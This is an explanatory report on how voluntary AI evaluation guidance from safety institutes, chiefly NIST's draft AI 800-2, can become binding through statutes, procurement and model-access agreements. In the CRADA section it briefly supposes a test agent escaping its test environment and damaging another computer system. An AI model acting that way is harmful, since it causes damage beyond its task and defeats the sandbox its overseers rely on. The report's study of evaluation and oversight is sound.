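# The legal status of AI safety institutes' evaluation guidance, and how it can become binding

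## What AI safety institutes publish and what "voluntary" means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and publishes methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and other countries, including Japan and Singapore, followed in 2024. Much of what these institutes publish is evaluation guidance, meaning documents that recommend how to test an AI model or report the results, such as how many times to repeat a test or how to state the uncertainty in a score. The institutes describe this guidance as voluntary, and almost none of them can order a company to follow it. It can still become binding, for example when a government buyer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a statute.

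### The institutes and their network

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. This report calls it "the US centre" because it has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often provided versions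 with safeguards reduced or removed.

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does this work and maintains Inspect, free software for running evaluations. UK Government BEIS's *Best Practices for Evaluations* (BEIS is a former business ministry whose initials remain in the name of a government code repository) gives practical advice on tests in which one AI model grades another's answers. Ordinary error bars don't account for bias in the grader, so the paper recommends first collecting 50 to 100 human ratings, or ratings from a stronger model, and calibrating the grader against them.

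Japan relies on guidelines more openly than most countries. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) states that the country promotes AI safety mainly through soft law. It lists 24 entries under its headings for guidelines and only one statute specifically on AI, which came fully into force in September 2025.

Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and a related foundation maintains Moonshot, a software toolkit comparable to Inspect.

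These four belong to a ten-member network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. In February 2026 they published a list of testing practices they agreed on, along with the questions they had left open.

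### The guides and their status

NIST AI 800-1 is the oldest of the American guides. NIST released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The guide covers "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that can be used for harmful purposes as well as useful ones. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) presents the draft as best practices for developers who want to manage the risk that people will deliberately use their models to cause harm.

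NIST AI 800-2 is narrower and more technical. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and grades the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* identifies the main audience as technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. The practices follow the order of the work, from defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, to running the test, to analysing and reporting the result. According to the summary of the draft in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), benchmarks work best where tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well where the judgement is subjective or a human takes part.

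The newest American text, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), addresses that last gap. "SI" is the US government's abbreviation for super intelligence. An uplift study measures whether access to an AI system makes a person better at a task than they would be with, say, an internet search. A benchmark score shows what the model can answer, which is weaker evidence than an uplift study of what a novice could do with the answers.

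Japan's institute published two guides in 2024. One covers evaluation perspectives, meaning the aspects of an AI system's safety that an evaluator should examine. The other covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It points them to Inspect and Moonshot for ready-made benchmarks and explains how to choose a test, design the procedure and look for bugs. It does not cover red teaming, uplift studies or the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who wants to know how to report a score has to consult AI 800-2.

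| Guide | Subject | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Misuse risk | January 2025 | Second public draft; comments closed 15 March 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | 30 January 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift | 24 November 2026 | Initial public draft; comments open to 22 February 2027 |
| Japan, *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* | What to evaluate | 2024 | Published |
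| Japan, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* | Adversarial testing | 2024 | Published |
| The Network's best-practice document | Automated evaluations by third parties | July 2026 | Published |

NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2. In July 2026 the Network still cited the initial draft, calling it the most notable of the documents it had built on. NIST's *New Report* introduces a finished companion report, AI 800-3, on statistical models for analysing benchmark results. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the private American National Standards Institute (ANSI), records that NIST has also opened a draft, AI 200-2, on how organisations can build their own evaluations. AI 800-2 has been influential despite being a draft, but its draft status creates a practical difficulty for anyone who wants to attach legal consequences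 to it. The text can change, so a contract or statute that names it would have to specify which version counts.

### Four questions inside one word

Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law: written norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court or agency can enforce by themselves. The contrast is with binding force, the state in which departing from a text has a legal consequence, such as a fine, damages or the loss of a contract. "Voluntary" seems to place a document firmly on the soft side. In practice people use the word to answer at least four different questions, and the answers can diverge:

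- Does the wording command, or only recommend?
- Does the author have the power to make rules?
- Does some other legal act attach a consequence to the text?
- Can a firm afford to ignore it?

The guides in the table are advice, even where their wording is firm. NIST presents AI 800-2 as a contribution to "voluntary adoption" of good practice, and often words its recommendations gently. One passage, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes, advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The Princeton researchers, who study the reliability of AI agents, want firmer language. The draft lists the number of trials per test item as one setting among others, a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while they want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of the procedure. Even if NIST made these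 changes, the guidance would still be voluntary. The Network's document says that evaluators who measure typical performance "must" ensure that what they observe reflects how the model would behave in real use, but this is a condition of good measurement, with no penalty for failing to meet it.

Imperative wording matters legally only if the author has the authority to impose requirements. The US centre's task suggests that it lacks this authority. According to NIST, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, charged the centre in June 2025 with writing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

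Voluntary guidance can become binding when regulations or contracts require people to follow it. The standard American example is NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. According to *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, published on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, contractors have to implement SP 800-53 under the federal acquisition rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for government use. The article draws the comparison because NIST has released a draft on data-centre security that is also voluntary for private firms and could end up in procurement terms in the same way. SP 800-53 is a precedent for this mechanism, but it is not evidence that AI 800-2 will follow, since cybersecurity controls had years to settle before buyers depended on them and AI measurement is much younger.

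The content of a recommendation can also appear in a document with a different legal standing. The Network observes that an appendix to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is sound on its own terms, and external validity means that it holds outside the test. The institutes recommend much the same qualities. A developer subject to the European code therefore cannot determine its legal position by checking whether NIST's version is voluntary.

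Developers have commercial reasons both to follow the guidance and to ignore it. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the US centre will help the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, select and interpret benchmarks for the models that federal agencies try out. A developer that hopes to sell to those agencies therefore has a reason to report its scores in a form the centre's staff would respect. But running each task five times, as the Princeton team does, takes roughly five times as much computing as running it once, and reporting a wide margin of error does not help a product launch.

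Commercial pressure of this kind should not count as binding force, however strong it becomes, because guidance is binding only if departing from it has legal consequences. A supplier faces a legal consequence if a customer can terminate the contract because the supplier broke a reporting clause, but not if the customer simply prefers a rival whose report looks more careful. Calling the guidance "mandatory in practice" obscures this distinction. Calling it "merely voluntary" is also misleading, because a contract or statute can make guidance binding even if the institute that wrote it has no power to do so.

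### A fictional developer and a bare score

Consider a fairly ordinary case in which a fictional developer, Larkfield, releases a new model with a short safety report. One line of the report gives the model's score on a 200-question chemical weapons benchmark as 62 per cent. Larkfield's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards at 65 per cent, so Larkfield releases the model without them. The report includes no margin of error and no account of how Larkfield ran the test. NIST has remarked that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars.

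AI 800-2 also recommends, in Smith's summary, that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, and that they make qualified claims instead of stretching a result beyond its intended scope. According to the numbering in Princeton University's comment, Practice 2.1.2 of the draft covers documenting test settings, Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis and uncertainty, Practice 3.2 covers sharing evaluation details and data, and Practice 3.3 covers qualified claims.

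The omission matters to anyone who reads the score. If Larkfield asked each question once and the 200 questions are a fair sample of the subject, the standard error of a proportion p over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.62 and n = 200, that is about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 69, a range that includes the company's own threshold of 65.

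More runs would only partly narrow the interval. The draft distinguishes two sources of variation that add together. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. Repetition reduces only the first. If each source accounted for half of the variance, five runs per question would narrow Larkfield's interval to about 57 to 67, which still includes the threshold.

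An interval also does not capture the choice of settings. The Princeton researchers quote the draft's warning that the analysis may not account statistically "for factors such as prompt format". Internet access during the test and the amount of reasoning allowed before an answer can also change a score. With a dangerous capability, the worrying error is an underestimate. The Network cautions that evaluators may miss some of a model's abilities if they do not work to draw them out, and a determined user would presumably try more than one prompt. A reader of Larkfield's report cannot tell whether 62 per cent is the best score the evaluators could get from the model or only the first one they got.

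None of this has legal consequences for Larkfield. NIST cannot fine the company for ignoring AI 800-2 or make it publish a corrected report. A customer who relied on the figure has no claim based on AI 800-2 alone, because Larkfield never promised anyone that it would follow the draft. A regulator would have to identify a law that the company had broken, and AI 800-2 is not a law and would not become one when finalized. If Larkfield had invented the score, it might well have broken rules against deception, but by making a false statement rather than by omitting the error bar. If it had signed a contract promising to report its results as the January 2026 draft recommends, however, reporting the score without an error bar would be a breach.

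## Why the institutes have no power to make rules

NIST cannot fine Larkfield for leaving out an error bar because Congress has never authorised NIST to regulate AI developers. An American agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and NIST's statutes authorise it to measure, advise and assist. The US centre is a unit of NIST with no statute of its own, so it has no powers beyond NIST's. The British and Japanese institutes cannot make rules either, although their governments set them up differently.

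### What an American agency needs to bind a company

A US agency can impose a duty on a private company only if it has a delegation, a statutory provision in which Congress authorises it to make rules on a subject. It must also follow a rulemaking procedure, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets for most agencies. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes and considers public comments, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. Companies that break a valid rule face whatever penalty Congress has attached to it, though they can ask a court to strike down a rule they think is invalid.

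NIST's handling of AI 800-2, with its public draft and comment period, looks rather like this procedure, but Congress has not delegated to NIST the power to make such a rule. Even if NIST took AI 800-2 through every step of the 1946 act and called the result a rule, Larkfield could ignore it and argue in court that Congress had never authorised NIST to make it.

A bill from November 2026 illustrates how Congress could delegate rulemaking power. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would direct the Department of Commerce to make regulations for powerful models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, and could generally deploy it only after acting on the agency's recommendations.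 NIST's existing statutes contain no similar provisions.

### The statutes NIST works under

NIST's founding act dates from 1901 and is now section 272 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. It establishes NIST as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" and gives it thirteen functions. Most of these involve helping others, such as assisting industry with measurement methods, advising government and industry on technical problems, and cooperating with other bodies to establish codes and voluntary standards.

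NIST does not enforce the law even in weights and measures, the oldest part of its work. It keeps the national standards of measurement, and the act lets it "cooperate with the States" to make their weights and measures laws uniform. State or local inspectors enforce those laws, for example when a grocer's scale is wrong.

Section 272 gives NIST no clear power to make rules. It authorises the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, "to take all actions necessary and appropriate" to the act's purposes, but those purposes are those of a laboratory. The catch-all at the end of the act's list of activities covers only activities "similar to those specified". The Supreme Court also held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it regulates a matter of major economic or political significance, and compulsory testing of advanced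 AI models would very likely count as one.

Congress has explicitly limited NIST's authority where its work comes closest to setting norms for private industry. In 2014 it asked NIST to support voluntary standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It added that NIST's director "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" the use of specific solutions, and it barred federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using the information companies share in this work to regulate those companies. Congress presumably reasoned that companies would be franker with a laboratory that could not use their answers to take enforcement action. These limits apply only to the infrastructure work, so they do not settle what NIST may do about AI, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Congress had already given NIST a general power to regulate.

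Congress added the AI provisions, section 278h-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, on 1 January 2021. They clearly cover evaluation guidance, since they say NIST's director may support "best practices and voluntary standards" for trustworthy AI, and the subjects listed include safety, robustness, and auditing mechanisms and benchmarks. NIST therefore has a sound legal basis for writing AI 800-2 but none for enforcing it.

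Section 278h-1 uses the word "shall" to impose duties on NIST. For example, the agency had to work towards "a voluntary risk management framework" for AI within two years, and the framework could not require anyone to use specific products or services. No provision in the section requires a developer to do anything. The section also lets the director sign contracts, including cooperative research agreements. Under these provisions, NIST could bind a developer only through a contract, and the developer would first have to agree to it.

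### The exception: security standards for federal systems

NIST does write some standards that people have to follow. The statute responsible is section 11331 of title 40, which appears in OpenJurist's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards*. It works in steps:

1. NIST develops a standard and submits it to the Secretary of Commerce.
2. The Secretary decides within six months whether to issue it.
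3. If it is an information-security standard of the kind the statute describes, it "shall be compulsory and binding".
4. The President can disapprove or modify it, and an agency head can adopt something stricter.

SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls, came to bind federal agencies because a short mandatory standard, FIPS 200, requires them to select their controls from it. NIST supplied the expertise for both SP 800-53 and AI 800-2. They differ in legal force only because a statute orders the Secretary to make one kind of text compulsory.

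The statute is also limited to information systems that an executive agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or another organisation operates on an agency's behalf. National security systems fall under separate authority. The statute does not cover a developer that runs its own model on its own servers for the public.

The Secretary could perhaps use section 11331 for AI evaluation within the federal government. Apart from the security standards, the Secretary must make other standards for federal systems compulsory to the extent he finds this necessary to improve the systems' "efficiency of operation or security". An AI system that an agency runs is arguably a federal information system, so a willing Secretary might be able to require agencies, and the contractors who run systems for them, to follow some testing practices. This would still not oblige Larkfield to test a model that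 it sells to the public.

No equivalent of section 11331 applies to NIST's voluntary AI risk framework. In May 2026, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill "to require Federal agencies to use" the framework, which suggests that they were not already required to do so (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

### The US centre's mandate

No statute creates the US centre. Its current tasks come from a June 2025 press statement announcing the change to CAISI, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The centre was to work on guidelines and voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It was also to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

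Lutnick complained in the statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This is a slightly odd description of the institute he was renaming, which had never had the power to issue regulations. He did not give the new centre that power, and he could not have. A cabinet secretary can assign staff, set priorities and choose a name, but he can pass on only the powers that Congress has given him.

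The Department of Commerce can make binding rules where Congress has authorised it to. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which the statement lists among the centre's partners, makes such rules on exports under a statute authorising export controls. The centre is under the same Secretary, but no statute gives it similar power.

The centre's mandate barely changed when it became CAISSI in 2026. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks with "SI" in place of "AI", and the agreements and standards are still voluntary.

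### Institutes and regulators elsewhere

Britain's AI Security Institute is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set up its first version in 2023 without an act of Parliament, as they can with any team of civil servants. But the government cannot create new legal duties for companies unless Parliament legislates or gives a minister the power to make regulations. The institute can therefore ask, but not require, companies to let it test a model. It can also publish its findings and advise ministers. People who want it to do more have called for an AI bill.

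Placing an institute inside a ministry has advantages. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the British arrangement as a way to bring policy and technical decisions together. In Britain, the people who test models work for the ministers who would propose any law about the models.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has a looser arrangement. Its secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The Cabinet Office and the ministries decide policy and issue directives, and the institute studies evaluation methods and standards in response. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five technical organisations. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and acknowledges that its members work under different information-management policies, that its layers of governance make it hard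 to respond quickly, and that civil service pay makes it hard to recruit.

Japan's AI Promotion Act has not made the country's AI safety institute a regulator. Article 16 lets the government investigate matters such as deepfakes, and the institute plans to provide technical support. The government's Basic Plan of December 2025 also calls for roughly doubling the institute's staff, which would help it examine models but give it no new right to demand access to them.

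South Korea has gone further in putting its institute into law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an AI safety research institute. But the science ministry holds the powers to investigate and fine companies, so an institute can have a basis in statute without being a regulator.

The European Commission's AI Office contrasts most clearly with the institutes. Under the EU AI Act, the Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine them.

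| Body | Where it sits | Legal basis | Can it compel a developer? | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | NIST, Department of Commerce | Secretary's directive | No | 60 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial decision | No | 200 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | No | 30 |
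| South Korea's institute | A public research institute | AI Basic Act | No; the ministry holds the powers | – |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision, with powers under the EU AI Act | Yes | 60 |

According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's figures as of March 2026, the EU AI Office, which can compel developers, has no more staff than the US centre. The British institute, which cannot compel developers, has more than three times as many staff as either. A government that wants good evaluations needs to consider both staffing and legal power, since one does not imply the other.

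### Names, directors and missing reports

When a minister or secretary creates a body by decision, a later decision is enough to rename it, move it or change what it publishes. Much of this has happened to the US centre since 2025.

The second change of name shows how a statute can protect its wording from an executive order. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, on websites and in non-statutory documents. According to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) identifies the order as Executive Order 14434 and reports that, under Marine Corps guidance implementing it, the new term covers the same technologies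 as the statutory definition of AI.

By 30 September, NIST had applied the new vocabulary to its general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017). But a president cannot amend a statute by order, so section 278h-1 still refers to artificial intelligence. The centre's name, which was not in any statute, became CAISSI. This creates a minor problem for lawyers, because a contract from May 2025 that named the US AI Safety Institute would now be two names out of date. Its drafters would have been wise to add "or its successor".

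The centre's directors have changed faster than its name. The Associated Press reported, in Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, adds that a department official said Fall's appointment was interim from the start, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Officials then expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but they had not done so when the Associated Press published its report in November.

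The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to the same report. The assessment listed in the centre's news on NIST's site is of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. NIST has continued to publish methods, including its draft on uplift studies in late November. Nobody can sue over the halt in published assessments, because neither of NIST's two statutes requires the centre to publish them.

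News reports differ on what is happening to the centre's staff. On 12 October CNA relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, describes only a recent request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. Both accounts point to more White House control, but neither establishes that anyone has formally moved.

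People who follow the centre disagree about whether this is bad. Some critics told the Associated Press that they feared the White House would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The weak legal basis explains why the changes were so easy to make, but not why anyone wanted to make them. The British institute has no founding statute either, and ministers changed its name in 2025 without legislation. Yet it is much better funded. According to the Associated Press, the US centre's $10 million a year is only about an eighth of the British institute's budget. An institute without a statute can do well for as long as ministers support it, but it has little protection if they lose interest or try to influence its findings.

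### The bill to establish the centre in law

Members of both parties in Congress want to establish the centre by law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June with four co-sponsors. The 16 June draft would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. This would be the centre's fourth name, although the entry for the table of contents at the end of the draft still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

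The draft provides that the new section "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so the centre could not compel developers to act. Developers would enter into agreements voluntarily, and the centre would support the "voluntary adoption" of standards and assess their adoption and any barriers to it. The Secretary could also commission a study of whether the centre should have additional authority, which leaves that question open for a later Congress.

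The bill might even reduce the legal effect of an evaluation in one respect. Information that a developer gave the centre would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. Congress imposed a similar limit on NIST's infrastructure work in 2014, but section 278h-1 contains no such limit for AI. If Larkfield voluntarily gave the centre test records showing that its 62 per cent was the lowest of five scores, a state regulator would have to obtain that evidence elsewhere.

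The bill would also not have prevented most of the events of 2026. Under it, only Congress could change the centre's name or move it out of NIST. The Secretary would have to appoint a qualified director within three months, but the director would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The director "may" release an evaluation under the draft, so the centre could still lawfully stop publishing, as it has now. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would make a close relationship with the White House official without making the centre more independent of it. The whole section would expire after five years.

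The centre's budget would probably change more than its powers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, compared with at most $10 million appropriated for 2026. Obernolte himself called the figure "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the draft's limit of 15 specialist staff, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

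The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, but by mid-September it had not reached the House floor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports Obernolte's view that Congress could combine it with related bills for a vote in December. The provision on the centre began as section 102 of a combined bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from early June. Recombining the pieces would save floor time, but the draft would also override many state AI laws, and that part has attracted the most opposition. If the pieces are recombined, this opposition might prevent the centre from getting its statute, even though the dispute has little to do with the centre.

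In late November, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The version Vedomosti describes would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, so it is probably the wider package or a later text rather than the bill Obernolte introduced on 18 June. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. If the House and the Senate do not both pass the bill before the new Congress begins, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

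## Agreements that give governments access to models before release

Neither the US centre nor the British institute can demand to test a model, so both need the developer's consent. An access agreement lets a government institute test a developer's model, often before release. Such agreements could be the quickest way to give evaluation guidance legal force, because a developer can bind itself by contract without a new statute. Governments do not seem to have used them for this purpose. Britain's published memoranda with five AI companies, and Australia's with one, all state that they have no legal effect. NIST describes the American agreements as covering access and research, and mentions no duty to test in a particular way or to hold back a release.

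### What makes an agreement enforceable

An access agreement can take the form of a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or an ordinary contract. An MOU is a written statement of intended cooperation, and its drafters usually mean it to be unenforceable. A CRADA is a contract that US law allows federal laboratories to sign with outside parties. The parties to an ordinary contract can agree to almost anything lawful.

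Businesses often sign an MOU before a contract. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had signed a non-binding MOU with OpenAI about the next phase of their partnership, and that the two companies were still working on the contractual terms of a "definitive agreement".

A court deciding whether to enforce a document asks whether the parties intended to be bound, and the document's title does not settle that. English courts presume this intention in business dealings unless the parties clearly state otherwise. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, a British case from the 1920s about the sale of carbon paper, the parties had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement. The House of Lords refused to enforce the arrangement as a whole but enforced individual orders that the seller had accepted under it. Access to AI models could work the same way, with a non-binding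 memorandum about the relationship and a binding confidentiality agreement for each test.

The parties must also exchange something of value, which lawyers call consideration. A developer's promise of access is probably unenforceable if the developer gets nothing in return, but free testing by government specialists counts as consideration. The terms must be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them. A promise of "access to the release version for 20 working days" would meet that test, unlike a promise of "close cooperation on safety". In the United States, the official who signs must also have authority to commit the government, and the company bears the risk if the official does not.

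Even a valid contract is of little use without a good remedy for breach. Courts usually award damages for financial loss, but a government loses little money when it misses a chance to test a model. It could ask a court to order the developer to hand over the model, but the developer might release it before the court ruled. A careful drafter would therefore include an agreed sum that the developer must pay for each missed test, small enough that a court would not strike it down as a penalty.

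### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

The US centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The parties also planned joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute intended to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

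*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the two memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement does not address the question, but the description is probably right. "Memorandum of Understanding" is the usual title for a non-binding document, and these memoranda establish a framework for access, which is weaker than promising access by a certain date. A definite answer would depend on their wording, which the announcement does not reproduce.

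On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* calls them only "agreements", so they could be MOUs, CRADAs or something else. The agreements provide for evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research. They also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

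Some wording in the May announcement suggests that the terms are loose. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer presumably remains free to reject the centre's advice. The drafters also built in flexibility to respond to advances in AI, which is sensible in a field that changes every few months, but a flexible promise is harder to enforce than a precise one. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, but the announcement does not establish that they have to.

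Both announcements omit most of what a lawyer would want to know, including the length of the agreements, how much notice the centre gets before a release, the rules on confidentiality and liability, and how to end the arrangement. The 2024 announcement also does not define a "major" new model, so a developer could withhold an incremental update and argue that the agreement never covered it.

NIST also disclosed in May that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not name the partners in that passage, but MeriTalk and the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identify them as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear which terms changed. The directives put national security first, so the renegotiated agreements may well do the same.

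According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials soon told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements while they completed Executive Order 14409, on early access to models. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Taking down a press release does not cancel an agreement, but it does make it harder for anyone outside the government to hold the parties to what they announced.

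### What a CRADA would add

The US centre already uses cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) for other work. It has had one since February 2025 with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The partnership has produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes, FedScoop reports. Staff from Scale and the centre built the test together, so the agreement is not an example of a developer giving the government early access to its own model. NIST also lists a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit.

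The rules for CRADAs are in section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. The laboratory contributes staff, facilities, equipment or other resources but not money, while the outside party can contribute any of these as well as money. The contributions must go towards "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission. An access agreement could easily meet this definition, since the developer would provide a model and the centre would provide testers. Because both sides contribute, there would be little doubt that each gives the other something of value.

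Most of the duties that the statute attaches to a CRADA concern confidentiality and inventions:

| Subject | What section 3710a provides |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets and confidential business information from the company | The government must not disclose them |
| Results of the joint work that would count as confidential if they had come from the company | The laboratory may protect them for up to five years, including from freedom of information requests |
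| Inventions made wholly or partly by laboratory staff | The company can choose an exclusive licence in an agreed field, and the government keeps a free licence |
| Inventions made only by the company's staff | The company may keep ownership, and normally gives the government a free licence |
| Liability | No rule on who pays if something goes wrong |
| Access dates, test methods and release decisions | No rule |

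These terms suit a laboratory that is developing a new material with a manufacturer. For AI testing, the most important term is the confidentiality rule, which binds the government and so protects developers that hand over unreleased models. Liability also matters, for example if a test agent escapes its test environment and damages someone else's computer system, but the parties would have to address it in the agreement itself. Agencies' standard CRADA forms usually contain a liability clause.

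The statute's one specific sanction against companies applies when a company breaks a promise to manufacture products based on the joint inventions substantially in the United States. In exceptional circumstances, the government can then make the company license the invention to others. The statute has no equivalent sanction for a developer that fails to deliver a model for testing.

The parties could still add a delivery date, a testing method or even a condition on release, because nothing in section 3710a rules these out. They could therefore use a CRADA to make evaluation guidance binding if the developer agreed, but a CRADA does not do this by itself.

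### The British memoranda

Britain publishes the text of its memoranda with AI companies, which makes them much easier to assess. The companies usually sign with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute's parent ministry. The memoranda mostly cover economic growth and public services, with a short passage on security.

The earliest of the five agreements is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). It says the department and the company "will continue their research collaboration", through Anthropic's partnership with the institute, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. It does not commit Anthropic to providing a model, and it ends by stating that it is voluntary, not legally binding and "without prejudice to any binding agreements".

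Cohere, a Canadian developer, signed a similar document in June 2025. The security passage in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) states only that the work "may include exploring" research with the institute. Elsewhere in the text, Cohere promises access to its latest models to people on government-backed fellowships, but not to the institute's testers.

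The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. It has a section on exchanging technical information, which may include expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute. OpenAI describes the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore", which a company could probably break only by refusing to discuss the subject.

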